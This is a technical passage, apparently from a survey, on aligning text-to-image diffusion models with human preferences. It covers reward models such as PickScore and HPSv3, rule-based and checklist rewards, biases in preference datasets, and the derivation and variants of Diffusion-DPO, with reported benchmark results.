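Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. PickScore's version of the loss can also use ties, with a target probability of one half. PickScore trained in less than an hour on eight GPUs, while HPSv3 used 48 GPUs. Overfitting is a problem with small datasets. To limit it, Xu and colleagues froze 70 per cent of BLIP's transformer layers, which gave their best results.

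A score difference converts directly into a probability. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, measured an average PickScore of 20.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 21.03 for the same model after Diffusion-DPO. For two images with exactly those scores, the difference is 0.38 and the chance that people prefer the second is

$$\sigma(0.38) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.38}} \approx 0.59.$$

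HPSv3 scored the same two models at 5.98 and 6.80. That difference of 0.82 would give a preference probability of 69 per cent, so a gain in points means little unless the reader knows which reward model produced it.

HPSv3 predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two images' distributions. If the means differ by 1 point and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is about 68 per cent, compared with 73 per cent from the means alone. Uncertain pairs therefore influence the scores less. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic and 0.6 on HPDv3. The choice of backbone had a much larger effect. With the same training data, accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.5 per cent with CLIP, 66.3 with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL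 and 76.9 with the 7-billion-parameter version.

### How well the scores predict human choices

Ma and colleagues compared reward models on held-out pairs from all four datasets. The creators of the first three datasets measured how often two people made the same choice, and the last row shows their results.

| | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
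| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| Another person | 65.3% | 68.0% | 78.1% | – |

An accuracy of 65 per cent is reasonable, because people agree with each other no more often than that on ImageReward's data. A reward model can be more accurate than a single person because it learns from many people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. HPSv3 is the best general choice of these five, though its large lead on HPDv3 is partly due to training on the same kind of data.

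These averages probably overstate how useful the scores are in training. HPDv2 contains many easy pairs, in which one generator is much better than the other. HPSv2 agreed with people on 97 per cent of pairs between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and LAFITE, a much weaker generator, but on only 72 per cent of pairs between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. During reinforcement learning, all the images for a prompt come from one model, so most comparisons are hard.

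Reward models are also weak at checking whether an image matches its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by pairing each image with one correct and one wrong description, so that the image's beauty could not affect the result. On a test of where objects are, PickScore chose the correct description 50.6 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and HPSv3 did so 85.9 per cent of the time. On one of two counting tests, PickScore was correct 52.8 per cent of the time and HPSv3 62.7 per cent.

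Su and colleagues attribute the loss to preference training itself. Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as HPSv3's starting point, scored 97.0 per cent on the position test and 70.5 per cent on the counting test. Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL, so this may not be a true before-and-after comparison. But Su and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's pairs. Neither LoRA nor freezing most of the layers prevented it.

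Their explanation is that the two images in an ordinary pair differ in both beauty and accuracy, so a model can predict most choices from beauty alone. They therefore add training pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. The resulting reward model predicted human choices about as well as existing ones or better. When they used it for reinforcement learning, the image model's GenEval score was on average 5.5 per cent higher than with other reward models.

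Some newer reward models write out their reasons before judging. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind predicted human choices better than every open model that outputs only a score. One of the test sets it used, GenAI-Bench, is somewhat unreliable because *RubricRM* (2026) found wrong preference labels and mismatched images in it.

### Scores computed by rule

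When a prompt has a checkable answer, a rule can replace the reward model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used GenEval's object detector to find the objects in each image and scored counting prompts by

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects in the image and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four apples, an image with four scores 1, and an image with three or five scores 0.75. The formula has no lower limit, so nine apples score −0.25. For prompts about colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. Partial credit matters because a model that almost never gets everything right would otherwise receive hardly any signal.

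For written text, the prompts describe a sign with given words on it, and the reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right).$$

Here $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. If the sign should read "COFFEE" and the image shows "COFEE", one of the six letters is missing, so the reward is 0.83.

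Rules need no human choices, and anyone can see why an image got its score. But each rule measures only one property, and only as accurately as its detector or text reader allows. If the prompt asks for four apples, an ugly picture of four apples gets full marks. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image model, lists GenEval results for reference only, citing a substantial gap between that benchmark and human preference. Learned scores have the opposite weakness. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. For a training run meant to improve counting or spelling, a rule is the better main signal, with a learned score added to protect the look of the images.

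### Checklists answered by a vision-language model

Most prompts don't fit a formula, but a language model can break them down into simple questions for a vision-language model to answer. *LatentUM* (2026) asks whether each object is present, how many there are, what colour or material they have, and how they are placed. For a prompt with a teddy bear, the questions include whether a complete bear is visible, how many there are, and what colour it is.

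The reward multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answers. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.16, while the average would be 0.67. A single wrong detail can therefore lower the reward sharply, which suits prompts where every detail matters. However, one badly worded question can also give a good image a low score.

Questions can depend on each other. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the judge answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", the last for questions that do not apply to the image or that it cannot settle. By default, "irrelevant" earns no credit, so an image that leaves out a requested hat also loses credit for the question about the hat's colour.

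*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) extends the idea to weighted written criteria. Separate criteria show whether an image scored well for its content or merely for its brightness and saturation, which a single learned score hides. Checklists still depend on the judge model's visual accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.5 per cent on Su and colleagues' counting test, which suggests that a detector may be safer for counts.

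### Whose taste, and which images

Preference data reflect the tastes of the people who took part. Pick-a-Pic's users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Fifty of HPDv2's 57 annotators were 35 or younger, and the annotators worked from machine-translated prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that HPDv2 may reflect the annotators' biases and that it neglects uses such as logos and graphic design, where people judge images by different standards.

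Disagreement among annotators is also lost in the data. In HPDv2's training set, one annotator ranked each group of images, and the dataset does not record which one, so a reward model cannot distinguish a careless choice from an unusual taste. Ma and colleagues collected many votes per pair, but trained HPSv3 only on the annotated pairs where confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95 per cent. This filter removes noise, but also the pairs on which tastes differ most. Wallace and colleagues saw the effect of this lost disagreement in their trained SDXL, which tended toward vivid, dramatic images, and they point out that some people prefer quieter scenes.

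Preference datasets also become outdated. Pick-a-Pic's images come from models from 2023 or earlier, yet *FestDPO* (2026) still used the dataset's second version. PickScore's accuracy fell from 79.8 per cent on HPDv2 to 65.6 per cent on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators. Harder pairs probably don't explain the drop, because annotators agreed with each other more on HPDv3. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million more recent votes, covering more than 100 image models.

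A choice between two images does not mean that either is good. Chen and colleagues show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic that have visible defects and unnatural colours. Such pairs can still improve a model, since the loss uses the difference between the images, but they do not train it to avoid a defect that both images share.

### Pairs from real photographs

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a photograph as the winner and a damaged copy of it as the loser. They took professional photographs from HPDv3 and kept those with above-average colourfulness. They used a saliency detector, which finds the part of an image that draws the eye, to mark a region in each photograph. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 then redrew that region from the caption, usually making it worse. They discarded copies with no visible damage and kept 512 pairs.

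Training has two stages. The first teaches the model to favour the photographs over its own images, because photographs are so unlike its usual output that pairs alone help little. The second applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to the pairs. These are the average scores, on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts for version 1.5 and on DrawBench, another prompt set, for version 3.5 Medium:

| Model and training data | PickScore | HPSv3 |
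|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 5.98 |
| with 851,293 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 |
| with 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 10.03 |
| with 851,293 human-labelled pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 |
| with 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 |

In a small study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the version 3.5 model trained on photographs to the baselines.

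Matching the results of 851,293 labelled pairs with 512 unlabelled ones is impressive, but the method still relied on human preferences. Chen and colleagues chose the 512 pairs by the PickScore of their photographs, and PickScore was trained on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users. Evaluating the results with HPSv3 is also questionable, because its training data included photographs from the same collection as those in the pairs.

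The damaged copies also contributed less than one would expect from the design. On version 1.5, the first stage alone raised PickScore from 20.65 to 20.87, the second stage alone raised it to 20.74, and both together raised it to 21.04. Replacing the damaged copies with new images generated from the captions worked about as well.

The winning images can also be AI-generated. When Chen and colleagues used popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.57 and beat the photograph-trained model on all six automatic scores. These images were popular because people liked them, so they are another form of human preference data. Most likely, a few hundred carefully chosen winners can replace a very large number of mediocre ones.

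### Preferences of individual users

All the scores so far give an image the same value for everyone. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* takes the opposite approach.

This 2026 paper introduces a dataset of 70,000 ratings from 200 users, about 350 each, and a reward model that takes both the image and information about the user as input. The model predicted users' ratings better than existing reward models, and the researchers used it to steer an image generator toward one person's taste.

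Pick-a-Pic allows a similar test because it links each choice to an anonymous user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each user's past choices and uses it to steer a frozen image model. For the test with real users, the researchers took the 631 people with the most comparisons, about one in seven users in the original training set, and held out 50 pairs from each. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the method works for newcomers who have made few choices.

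*Premier* (2026) instead learns an embedding for each user, a vector that adjusts the images the model generates. Human evaluators preferred its images to those of competing methods, but they were judging how well each image suited someone else's taste, and the users themselves might have chosen differently.

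## Training on fixed preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO trains the image model directly on preference pairs, instead of first training a reward model on them and then training the image model to score well. It turns each pair into a loss on the denoiser, so training generates no images and looks much like ordinary fine-tuning. Most later work on pairs starts from this method and fixes a particular fault in it.

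### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The method adapts Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, a 2023 technique for language models. DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With its normalising constant $Z(c)$ written out, the solution is

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

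Any reward therefore corresponds to a best model, and one can read the reward back from that model. $Z(c)$ is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible image, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the trained model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

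This is the loss for training a reward model, with the score defined as the log-ratio of an image's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the reference model. The loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

### Replacing the likelihood with denoising errors

A language model computes the likelihood of a text directly, by multiplying its word probabilities. A diffusion model has no such formula, because countless paths of noisier latents $x_1,\dots,x_T$ (with $T = 1000$ in Stable Diffusion's training schedule) lead to the same image $x_0$. Wallace and colleagues work around the lack of a formula in four steps.

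They begin by moving the whole problem from images to paths. The reward of an image becomes the average reward of the paths leading to it, and the usual upper bound, the divergence over whole paths, replaces the KL penalty. The same algebra as before then gives

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right),$$

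where the prompt is left out for brevity.

The likelihood of a path is a product of single denoising steps, so its logarithm is a sum of $T$ terms, or $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. This average is inside $-\log\sigma$, which is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss. Training can lower this bound one random step at a time.

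The bound still requires the paths the trained model would have taken to reach a given image, and nobody can sample those exactly. Wallace and colleagues replace them with paths from the forward process, which adds noise to the stored image. This is the least exact step in the derivation, because the two kinds of path agree only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly. The final loss is therefore an approximation and no longer a guaranteed bound.

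With the forward process in place, each log-ratio becomes a difference between two KL divergences, which measure how far each model's denoising step is from the ideal step back toward the stored image. All these steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so each divergence reduces to a scaled squared error in the predicted noise. Writing

$$E_\theta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

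for the trained model's error on the noised winner, and likewise for the loser and the reference model, the final loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(-\beta\left[(E_\theta^w - E_{\text{ref}}^w) - (E_\theta^l - E_{\text{ref}}^l)\right]\right).$$

The exact loss multiplies $\beta$ by a factor $T$ and a weight for each noise level. In practice, people treat the weight as constant and absorb both into $\beta$, which is why its values reach the thousands.

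### One training step

1. Take a prompt and its two stored images, and encode both images as latents.
2. Draw a noise level $t$ and add noise to both latents.
3. Run the trained denoiser on the two noisy latents, with the prompt, and measure its two errors.
4. Run the frozen reference model on the same inputs and measure its two errors, without storing gradients.
5. Combine the four errors into the loss, backpropagate through the trained denoiser and update its weights.

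At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so the errors cancel and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$ for every pair. Suppose $\beta = 5000$. After some training, the winner's error is 0.0001 lower than the reference model's and the loser's is 0.0001 higher. The bracket is then $-0.0002$, and multiplying it by $-5000$ gives 1, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$. Very different changes can produce the same loss:

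| Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −0.0001 | +0.0001 | 0.313 |
| −0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.313 |
| +0.0001 | +0.0003 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image, but the loss falls just as much because the error on the rejected image has grown even more. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that the model is improving, so it is worth plotting the error on preferred images separately.

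The gradient of the loss is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left(\nabla E_\theta^w - \nabla E_\theta^l\right),$$

where $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 once $z$ reaches 1, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. A larger $\beta$ makes this happen after a smaller change in the errors, which is how $\beta$ keeps the model near its reference.

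Values of $\beta$ from different papers are not always comparable. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of one half in front of each squared error, so the same $\beta$ of 5000 and the same changes in error give $z = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.474.

### What the original experiment found

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the SDXL base model on Pick-a-Pic, in batches of 2,048 pairs. Values of $\beta$ between 2,000 and 5,000 worked well. They used 2,000 for the main results with version 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL, and set the learning rate by the rule

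$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{2000}{\beta}\times 2.048\times10^{-8},$$

which gives about $2.0\times10^{-8}$ and $0.8\times10^{-8}$. They explain the rule by noting that the gradient grows in proportion to $\beta$. That reasoning fits plain gradient descent better than the optimizers they used, AdamW and Adafactor, which already divide out most of the gradient's scale. With those, the rule mainly makes runs with a high $\beta$ take smaller steps. To monitor training, they generated images for 500 validation prompts and checked the median PickScore.

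In the human study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared images from the trained and untrained SDXL. They chose which image they preferred given the prompt, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which fitted the description better. Five people judged each comparison, and the majority decided it. People preferred the trained model's image 70.0 per cent of the time on the 1,632 prompts of PartiPrompts, a broad test collection, and 64.7 per cent of the time on the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. The trained model also beat SDXL with its refinement model 69 per cent of the time on PartiPrompts and 64 per cent on HPSv2, although that pipeline has nearly twice as many parameters.

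These effects are large and based on human judgments across many prompts, and the study remains some of the best evidence that training on preference pairs works. The gain also extended to making requested changes to real images, where people preferred the trained model's edit in 65 per cent of cases and the original model's in 24 per cent, with the rest tied.

SDXL improved even though its images already scored higher on PickScore than those in the training set, including the preferred ones, so the improvement could not have come from copying the preferred images. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the preferred images alone, any amount of training made it worse.

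They also tried replacing the human choices with automatic ones, using PickScore to relabel every pair before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the human study on PartiPrompts, the model's win rate over the original was 59.8 per cent when trained on the users' own labels and 63.3 per cent when trained on PickScore's. PickScore was itself trained on choices by the same kind of users, so its labels probably replaced individual mistakes and unusual tastes with the typical choice. Labels from other scorers shifted the model toward whatever those scorers measure. Training on labels from an aesthetic predictor made the images look better but match the prompt somewhat less well, while training on labels from CLIP improved the match.

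Diffusion-DPO helps with the content of images as well as their style. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues tested the released Diffusion-DPO weights for SDXL on GenEval. The overall score rose from 53.4 to 59.6 per cent. Counting improved from 39.1 to 46.6 per cent and giving each object its own colour from 17.8 to 29.5 per cent, but placing objects correctly improved only from 11.0 to 13.3 per cent.

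### The test on Stable Diffusion 3

In Stable Diffusion 3's preference stage, Esser and colleagues carried the method over to flow matching. The natural change to the loss is to measure each of the four errors on the velocity:

$$E_\theta^w = \|v_\theta(x_t^w,t,c) - (x_1^w - x_0^w)\|^2$$

A value of $\beta$ tuned on SDXL does not carry over to flow-matching models that predict velocity. The squared error in velocity is larger than the squared error in noise by a factor of $1/(1-t)^2$, so the same $\beta$ has a much stronger effect at high noise levels.

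Raters preferred the trained models, but with only 128 prompts and about three votes on each, the margin of error is between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on how strongly votes on the same prompt agree. The study can show that the method works on such a model, but it gives little information about how well.

On GenEval, besides the gain in counting, the larger model's score for drawing two requested objects rose from 0.84 to 0.89, and its colour score rose from 0.74 to 0.83. The drop in its placement score may be partly noise, but SDXL barely improved on placement either, so ordinary preference pairs probably carry little information about where things should be. People seldom reject an otherwise better picture because a dog is on the wrong side of a cat, and PickScore does no better than chance at distinguishing correct placement from incorrect.

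### When the preferred image gets worse

In practice, training tends to produce the outcome in the last row of the table of losses. When Fu and colleagues tracked Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the errors on winners and losers both rose while the gap between them widened as intended. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. A likely reason is that pretraining has already pushed the winner's error close to its minimum, while the loser's can rise without limit. The easiest way to widen the gap is then to raise the loser's error, which tends to raise the winner's too because the same weights produce both images.

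Their remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, shrinks the loser's part of the gradient whenever it would hurt the winner. Suppose the loser's gradient carries a weight $\lambda$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the winner's error changes by about

$$-\eta\left(\|\nabla E^w\|^2 - \lambda\,\nabla E^w\cdot\nabla E^l\right),$$

which is zero or negative as long as $\lambda \le \|\nabla E^w\|^2 / (\nabla E^w\cdot\nabla E^l)$. If the two gradients point in unrelated or opposite directions, the loser does no harm and $\lambda$ stays at 1. Computing these gradients for every weight makes a step 72 per cent slower, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients at the denoiser's output, $g^w$ and $g^l$, which the loss provides anyway:

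$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}, \quad\text{limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin that makes up for the shortcut. They set it to 0.9 for version 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL. These are the average scores on the HPSv2 prompts:

| Training | PickScore, version 1.5 | HPSv2, version 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | HPSv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.88 | 0.2697 | 22.90 | 0.2900 |
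| fine-tuning on winners only | 21.68 | 0.2838 | 22.28 | 0.2883 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.2743 | 22.88 | 0.2927 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 21.74 | 0.2827 | 23.08 | 0.2938 |

Adding the safeguard to Diffusion-DPO raised every score in the table. On version 1.5, ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred images (the winners-only row) did much better than Diffusion-DPO alone and about as well as Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern. Averaged over five automatic scorers on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, fine-tuning on winners beat the original version 1.5 in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 69.4 per cent for Diffusion-DPO.

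The data almost certainly explains this. Most of Pick-a-Pic's images come from better models than version 1.5, so its winners are good examples for version 1.5 to copy, but training SDXL to copy them makes it worse because they are poor examples for that model. This also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the model's own best images achieved almost nothing. In the original Diffusion-DPO study, fine-tuning version 1.5 on winners looked much weaker, with a win rate of 55.5 per cent. Wallace and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-9}$, about a twentieth of the rate in Kang and colleagues' runs, which probably limited its effect.

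This complicates any claim about version 1.5, including claims for the safeguard. When $\mu = 0.9$ and the winner and loser errors are similar in size and direction, only about a tenth of the loser's gradient remains, so the method moves toward plain fine-tuning on winners. Fu and colleagues also applied the safeguard to DSPO, a related loss that already gives the winner more weight as training goes on. It made almost no difference, with a win rate of 52 per cent over DSPO alone. I put more weight on the SDXL result, which is smaller but can't be explained by copying, and on a test with Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter transformer. Diffusion-DPO raised that model's HPSv2 score only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the version with the safeguard raised it to 0.3082.

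### A reference model that stays behind

The frozen reference keeps training stable, but it also limits how much the model can change. Simple ways to loosen this limit don't work well. When Kang and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model collapsed, and lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 did not change the average win rate.

They instead replace the reference with the current model every few dozen steps. The formula for the loss stays the same, but $E_{\text{ref}}$ now comes from a more recent model. Without a limit, this ruins the images, because each new reference lets the model drift further in the next stretch of training. So they estimate how far the reference has moved from the pretrained model by comparing the two models' denoising errors on a few winners from the batch. Once the distance passes a threshold, they stop updating the reference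 for the rest of the run.

Their other change concerns the noise level. The noisiest steps come first in generation and settle the composition of the picture, yet the preference signal there is weak: the gap between winner and loser is small and more often has the wrong sign. They therefore draw these steps more often and multiply $\beta$ by a factor that is larger for them. The ablation on version 1.5 separates the parts:

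| Moving reference | More of the noisiest steps | Larger $\beta$ at those steps | Average win rate over version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 69.4% |
| no | yes | no | 67.8% |
| yes | no | no | 76.8% |
| yes | yes | no | 77.0% |
| yes | yes | yes | 78.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the moving reference. Drawing the noisiest steps more often hurts on its own and adds almost nothing in combination, so someone short of time could leave it out. Kang and colleagues evaluated both the released Diffusion-DPO weights and their own rerun of the method, and the rerun's win rate was 2.3 points higher. The last row improves on the one before it by less than that, so its gain may not be a real difference.

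In the final version of their paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the full method directly with other trained models. On SDXL, it beat Diffusion-DPO in 60.9 per cent of comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat Diffusion-DPO in 67 to 70 per cent of comparisons, depending on the prompts, and beat a model fine-tuned on the winning images in 56 to 61 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the moving reference helps the model learn the preferences themselves. The loss treats the change in denoising error as a reward, so a trained model can be tested by how often it assigns the higher reward to the image people chose. On 5,000 held-out pairs, Kang and colleagues measured 60.1 per cent for their method and 48.3 for the released Diffusion-DPO weights, which is no better than chance. Wallace and colleagues had reported 60.8 per cent for version 1.5 and 72.0 for SDXL, the latter higher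 than PickScore's 64.2. I don't know why the two Diffusion-DPO results for version 1.5 differ. The reward for one image varies a good deal with the noise level and the noise itself, and Wallace and colleagues averaged it over ten random levels, so differences in averaging may explain part of the gap.

### Final labels on noisy intermediate images

People compare finished images, but Diffusion-DPO applies their preference at every noise level, which assumes that the preferred image was better throughout the denoising process. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People prefer the one with the better layout, even though the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. In the steps that produce fine detail, training on this preference therefore teaches the model to favor the merged leg.

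Their method, step-by-step preference optimization or SPO, creates new pairs during generation. From one noisy latent $x_t$, the sampler produces four candidates for the next latent. A preference model picks the best and the worst, and the DPO loss compares the probabilities of those two steps:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right)$$

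Generation then continues from one of the four, chosen at random. Both candidates have the same parent, so they share a layout and differ in detail. Each probability is also a Gaussian that the program can evaluate exactly, which removes the need for the bound and the substituted noise process.

Because the preference model has to score unfinished images, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned PickScore on Pick-a-Pic pairs with equal noise added to both images and the noise level as an extra input. In otherwise identical runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the final PickScore was 21.43 with this adapted preference model and 20.28 with the ordinary one, compared with 20.53 before training. Continuing generation from a random candidate was just as important as adapting the preference model. When generation always continued from the best candidate, the score fell to 17.87, probably because the diffusion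 model then trained only on an unusually good sequence of latents that would not occur in normal use.

In a study with ten people and 300 pairs of SDXL images, participants preferred SPO's image for visual appeal in 58 per cent of cases and Diffusion-DPO's in 23 per cent. The gap was much narrower for how well the image matched the prompt, at 34 per cent to 24, with the rest tied. On GenEval, Diffusion-DPO scored higher, with 59.6 per cent to SPO's 55.2. This trade-off follows from SPO's design, because a model can't learn layout from pairs of images that share the same layout. SPO is therefore the better choice only for people who care more about visual appeal than about getting the right objects in the image.

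SPO also needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, because otherwise the four candidates would be identical. Liang and colleagues conclude that SPO cannot be used with flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, whose standard sampler is deterministic. This conclusion looks too strong, because Flow-GRPO has since added noise to such a sampler without changing the distribution of images the model generates.

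Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, keep the stored pairs and attack the random noise instead. The noisy latents in Diffusion-DPO have no particular connection to the path by which the model would produce the image. InPO runs the deterministic sampler backwards, a procedure called DDIM inversion, to find a latent $x_t$ from which the model would roughly arrive at that image. The loss keeps its four errors, but the target changes from the added noise $\epsilon$ to

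$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \frac{x_0(t) - x_0}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the noise that inversion finds, $x_0(t)$ is the model's one-step estimate of the clean image, and $\sigma_t$ is the ratio of noise to image in $x_t$. If the denoiser predicted this target, it would go from $x_t$ to the stored image in one step.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, InPO reached a median PickScore of 21.89 on the HPSv2 prompts, compared with 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO. It trained for 400 steps and used about a quarter of Diffusion-DPO's GPU time. This run began from a model already fine-tuned on the winning images, but InPO kept most of its advantage when it started from the original model, scoring 21.76. On SDXL the lead was smaller. InPO's image had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's in 59 per cent of comparisons, but a higher CLIP score, which measures the match with the prompt, in only 47 per cent.

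### Pairs from the current model

A fixed dataset shows faults that some other model made in the past. As training goes on, the model's own images look less and less like the stored ones, and the loss does not measure any new faults. The remedy is to generate pairs during training and label them with a reward model. This loses some of the simplicity that made Diffusion-DPO attractive, because each round requires generating images. The model can also learn to exploit the reward model.

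Generating new pairs during training does not guarantee a better result than using stored ones. D3PO, an early method of this kind, generates two images for a prompt, uses a preference model to pick the better one, and applies that preference to every denoising step. In Liang and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, D3PO reached a PickScore of 20.76, while Diffusion-DPO, which uses stored pairs, reached 20.98. The comparison is slightly unfair because D3PO was trained on only 4,000 prompts.

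The Nash method that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 treats alignment as a game in which each new model tries to produce images that people would prefer to those of its predecessor. In theory, the best next model is

$$p_{\text{next}} \propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}\; p_{\text{prev}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; e^{P(x\,\succ\,p_{\text{prev}})/\eta},$$

where $P(x \succ p_{\text{prev}})$ is the chance that image $x$ beats a random image from the previous model, $\eta$ limits the size of each update, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In place of a single reference there is now a blend of the original model and the latest one. The practical loss has the same blend:

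$$-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\left[(E_\theta^w - E_\theta^l) - \gamma\,(E_{\text{ref}}^w - E_{\text{ref}}^l) - (1-\gamma)(E_{\text{prev}}^w - E_{\text{prev}}^l)\right]\right)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is exactly the Diffusion-DPO loss applied to new images. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss no longer includes the original model, so nothing keeps the model being trained close to its starting point.

Game theory plays a smaller role in the final algorithm than in its derivation. An exact update would need each image's win probability against the previous model, which takes a lot of computation to estimate, so Hu and colleagues use only the label saying which image won, inside the same logistic function as before. The resulting algorithm is Diffusion-DPO on fresh pairs with a partly moving reference. Its 3.7-point gain in win rate on version 1.5 and Kang and colleagues' ablation are fairly good evidence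 that a permanently frozen reference limits training, whatever the source of the pairs.

### When the labels are not in pairs

Many services collect a thumbs up or down on single images rather than comparisons between two images for the same prompt. Diffusion-KTO can train on these individual labels. It takes its loss from Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for language models. The reward is still the change in log-likelihood relative to the reference model. Training pushes this reward above a common baseline for images that people liked and below it for images they disliked.

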